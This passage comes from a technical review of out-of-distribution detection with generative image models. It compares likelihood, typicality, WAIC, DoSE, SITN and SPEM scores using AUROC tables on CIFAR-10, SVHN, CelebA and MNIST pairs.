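This formula does not help when the decoder has 256 outputs per pixel, because the lowest possible distortion is zero for every image. One would instead have to estimate the usual distortion for each pixel value from training images. No correction to the distortion can detect images that the VAE reconstructs as well as in-distribution images, and the CIFAR-10 VAE reconstructs SVHN very well.

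### Disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues suspected that OOD likelihoods are high partly by accident, because training does not constrain them. Independently trained models should then disagree about OOD images more than about ID ones. Their ensemble score is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), computed over five models with different starting weights:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

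Low WAIC values suggest OOD inputs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using WAIC instead of likelihood raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.075 to 1. Choi and colleagues found this puzzling because WAIC does not account for typicality. In a simulation with Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the origin, as was the density.

Other teams could not reproduce the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's WAIC scores overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10, and neither the choice of optimiser nor early stopping explained the difference. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.143.

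The units may be part of the reason, because the mean is in nats and the variance is in squared nats, so their balance changes with the unit. Under the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained in 2018, SVHN's likelihood advantage over CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image. If all the models assigned the same likelihood to each CIFAR-10 image, a standard deviation of 48 nats between models on SVHN would cancel this advantage. That standard deviation is only 0.02 bits per dimension, so small differences in training could determine whether WAIC works. If one computed WAIC in bits per dimension, the same variation would subtract only 0.0005 from the gap of 1.075.

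### Several statistics at once

Morningstar and colleagues attribute some overlap to the act of adding. Two images can have the same log-likelihood under Glow but very different latent densities and log-determinants. Their density-of-states estimator (DoSE) therefore computes several statistics $T_j(x)$ and asks how common each value is among training images:

$$\mathrm{DoSE}(x)=\sum_j\log \hat f_j\big(T_j(x)\big).$$

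Here $\hat f_j$ is a kernel density estimate, and a low total suggests that the input is OOD. For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts. For VAEs, they are the distortion, the rate, the importance-weighted likelihood, the encoder's entropy and its cross-entropy with the prior. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, but they are not, since the rate is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. A second version uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics jointly.

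The joint version helped most where in-distribution and out-of-distribution likelihoods coincide. With Glow trained on CelebA, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 was 0.404 using likelihood, 0.634 using typicality, 0.861 using separate densities and 0.949 using the joint boundary. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, separate densities reached an AUROC of 0.973 for detecting SVHN.

DoSE also scored 0.998 for MNIST with a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, but that VAE's likelihood already scored 0.931, so there was no reversal to correct. On CIFAR-100, which contains everyday objects and animals like those in CIFAR-10 but from different classes, the two versions scored only 0.569 and 0.571.

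### Testing the latent noise

DoSE still reduces the latent vector to its density, which for a standard Gaussian depends only on the vector's norm. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) instead examines how the values within the vector are distributed and arranged.

The method uses continuous normalizing flows, which transform noise into an image by following a learned velocity field. During training, the network learns to predict the direction $X-Z$ from mixtures $(1-t)Z+tX$ of a noise vector $Z$ and an image $X$ in varying proportions. Running the field backwards turns an image into a vector of 3,072 numbers. If the model is perfect and the image is in-distribution, these numbers are independent draws from a standard normal, so a goodness-of-fit test can treat a single image as a sample of 3,072 values.

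The method, SITN, computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values $Z_{(1)}\le\dots\le Z_{(D)}$ with the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$:

$$S_{AD}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(Z_{(i)})+\ln\big(1-\Phi(Z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

Sorting discards the positions, so this statistic cannot detect a spatial pattern such as a checkerboard. The other statistic is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. It is about 1 for independent noise and higher if some spatial frequencies dominate. SITN converts both statistics to percentiles among held-out ID images and takes the larger percentile. A cut-off of 95% on that maximum could flag up to 10% of ID images, so designers have to set the cut-off using the distribution of the maximum itself.

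Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow on each of three datasets and applied every score to the same models, except that WAIC used five flows:

| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity (PNG) | WAIC | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
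| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

They also altered CIFAR-10 images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression. SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for the likelihood. Its lowest score was 0.60, for changed contrast, and it scored below the likelihood on added Gaussian noise (0.91 against 1).

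The paper's narrow confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test images, not variation between trained flows. SITN is also known to wrongly flag some CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, because large areas of constant colour remain visible in the latent vector even for ID images.

A related score comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Bomatter and colleagues describe DiffPath, a detector by Heng and colleagues that measures the rate of change and curvature of the path between image and noise. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 and CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged but 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk. The apparent success came from the blur that enlargement adds.

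Differences in image preparation may also help explain why other results for this pair disagree. The plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.914 with Morningstar and colleagues' Glow, 0.756 with Choi and colleagues' Glow and 0.496 with the continuous flow, although the models also differ.

### Adding noise to raise entropy

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from the entropy decomposition and try to change the entropy term directly. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ were added to the OOD images only, the average ID score would exceed the average OOD score by at least

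$$\frac d2\log\!\Big(e^{2H(\text{OOD})/d}+2\pi e\sigma^2\Big)-H(\text{ID})-\mathrm{KL}(\text{ID},\text{model}).$$

They tried this with SVHN and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC approached 1 once $\sigma$ exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels. The bound predicts roughly this value. Noise of that size has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension, so the noisy SVHN images must average at least 3.40, which is close to the 3.464 that the 2018 Glow averaged on CIFAR-10.

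In practice, OOD images are not labelled in advance, so the SPEM method adds noise to each test image according to its similarity to stored ID images. It compares the images using features from a ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet. If $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity, SPEM adds noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$ and scores the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow.

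Kim and Yoon used a residual flow to compare their method with six likelihood-based scores on ten dataset pairs. The table shows five of these pairs, and its third column gives the best result among the six scores, excluding plain likelihood. In the noise-only version, the flow receives pure noise of the chosen strength instead of the image.

| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Best other baseline | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity λ alone |
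|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.934 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.923 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The similarity alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs, and Kim and Yoon do not claim otherwise. They take the noise-only result as evidence that entropy affects the flow's likelihoods more than content does. That result also means that the classifier detects the out-of-distribution inputs, while the flow only converts the noise strength back into a score.

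To test whether the flow adds anything when similarity is a weaker guide, they drew artificial values of $\lambda$ with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM then reached an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.82 on the three pairs with SVHN as the ID data. But the flow's plain likelihood reaches at least 0.995 on those pairs, so the added noise destroyed far more information than the artificial similarity supplied.

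### When a repair harms other pairs

A designer who does not know which out-of-distribution data a detector will receive needs a score that works both on reversed pairs and on pairs that likelihood already separates. *Resultant* (2024), a paper on detection with VAEs, explicitly states that a new score should match or beat likelihood on every pair. Many scores that do well on the well-known reversals fall short on pairs such as SVHN against CIFAR-10.

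For example, likelihood regret raised AUROC by 0.682 when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set and SVHN was the OOD set, but lowered it by 0.058 when the datasets were swapped. That loss increased the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.8% to 7.6%. With the same VAE and the swapped datasets, the complexity correction lowered AUROC from 0.982 to 0.524. CIFAR-10 images are more detailed than SVHN images, which makes them easy to detect as OOD, and the correction subtracts the effect of that detail from the score.

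The results with residual flows are less uniform. The complexity correction lowered the result for SVHN against CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.997 to 0.991, but lowered the result for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST from 0.979 to 0.341. It also scored 0.800 on CelebA against SVHN, where Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.077. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same correction will perform with another.

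DoSE and SITN come closest to meeting the criterion on colour images. With continuous flows, neither had an AUROC more than 0.003 below the likelihood's on the two pairs with SVHN as ID data. On mirrored MNIST digits, however, the version of DoSE with separate densities had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.839 for the likelihood.

### Compared with retraining under another β

Changing β alters the model and can lower its ELBO. The scores in this section do not change the trained weights, so the model's ID likelihood stays the same. Likelihood regret refits a temporary copy of the encoder, and SPEM alters only the image. These scores do require extra computation or extra information.

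The right-hand column below gives results for OOD photographs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The rows come from different models and OOD sets, so they do not form a ranking.

| Method | Needs beyond one trained model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood after training with β = 0.1, 0.5, 5 or 10 | A training run for each β | 0.442–0.474 (LSUN) |
| Likelihood regret | About 100 optimisation steps per image | 0.691 (LSUN) |
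| Complexity correction | A compressor suited to the data | 0.624 (LSUN) |
| Typicality, one image | Likelihoods of training images | 0.548 (CIFAR-100) |
| WAIC | Four more models | 0.532 (CIFAR-100) |
| DoSE, separate densities | Statistics of training images | 0.569 (CIFAR-100) |
| SITN | A continuous flow, held-out ID images | 0.671 (CelebA) |
| SPEM | A pretrained classifier, stored ID features | 0.983 (CelebA) |

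The first two rows can be compared directly because Xiao and colleagues used the same architecture. For LSUN, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.494 at β = 1, and none of the four other weights improved on this. Changing the score to regret at β = 1 raised the AUROC to 0.691. Combining the two changes gave no further improvement, since regret's AUROC was between 0.645 and 0.657 at the other weights.

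Most of the large gains on SVHN shrink on photographs that share CIFAR-10's textures. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. SPEM's 0.983 is the exception, but its classifier learned about objects from ImageNet's labels, and the ten dataset pairs do not include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

High AUROCs on similar images can also come from differences that have little to do with novelty. DoSE's joint version barely distinguished mirrored CIFAR-10 images from the originals (AUROC 0.502), but it detected mirrored CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.985. A mirrored face hardly looks new to a viewer, so the score may have responded to lighting or image processing.
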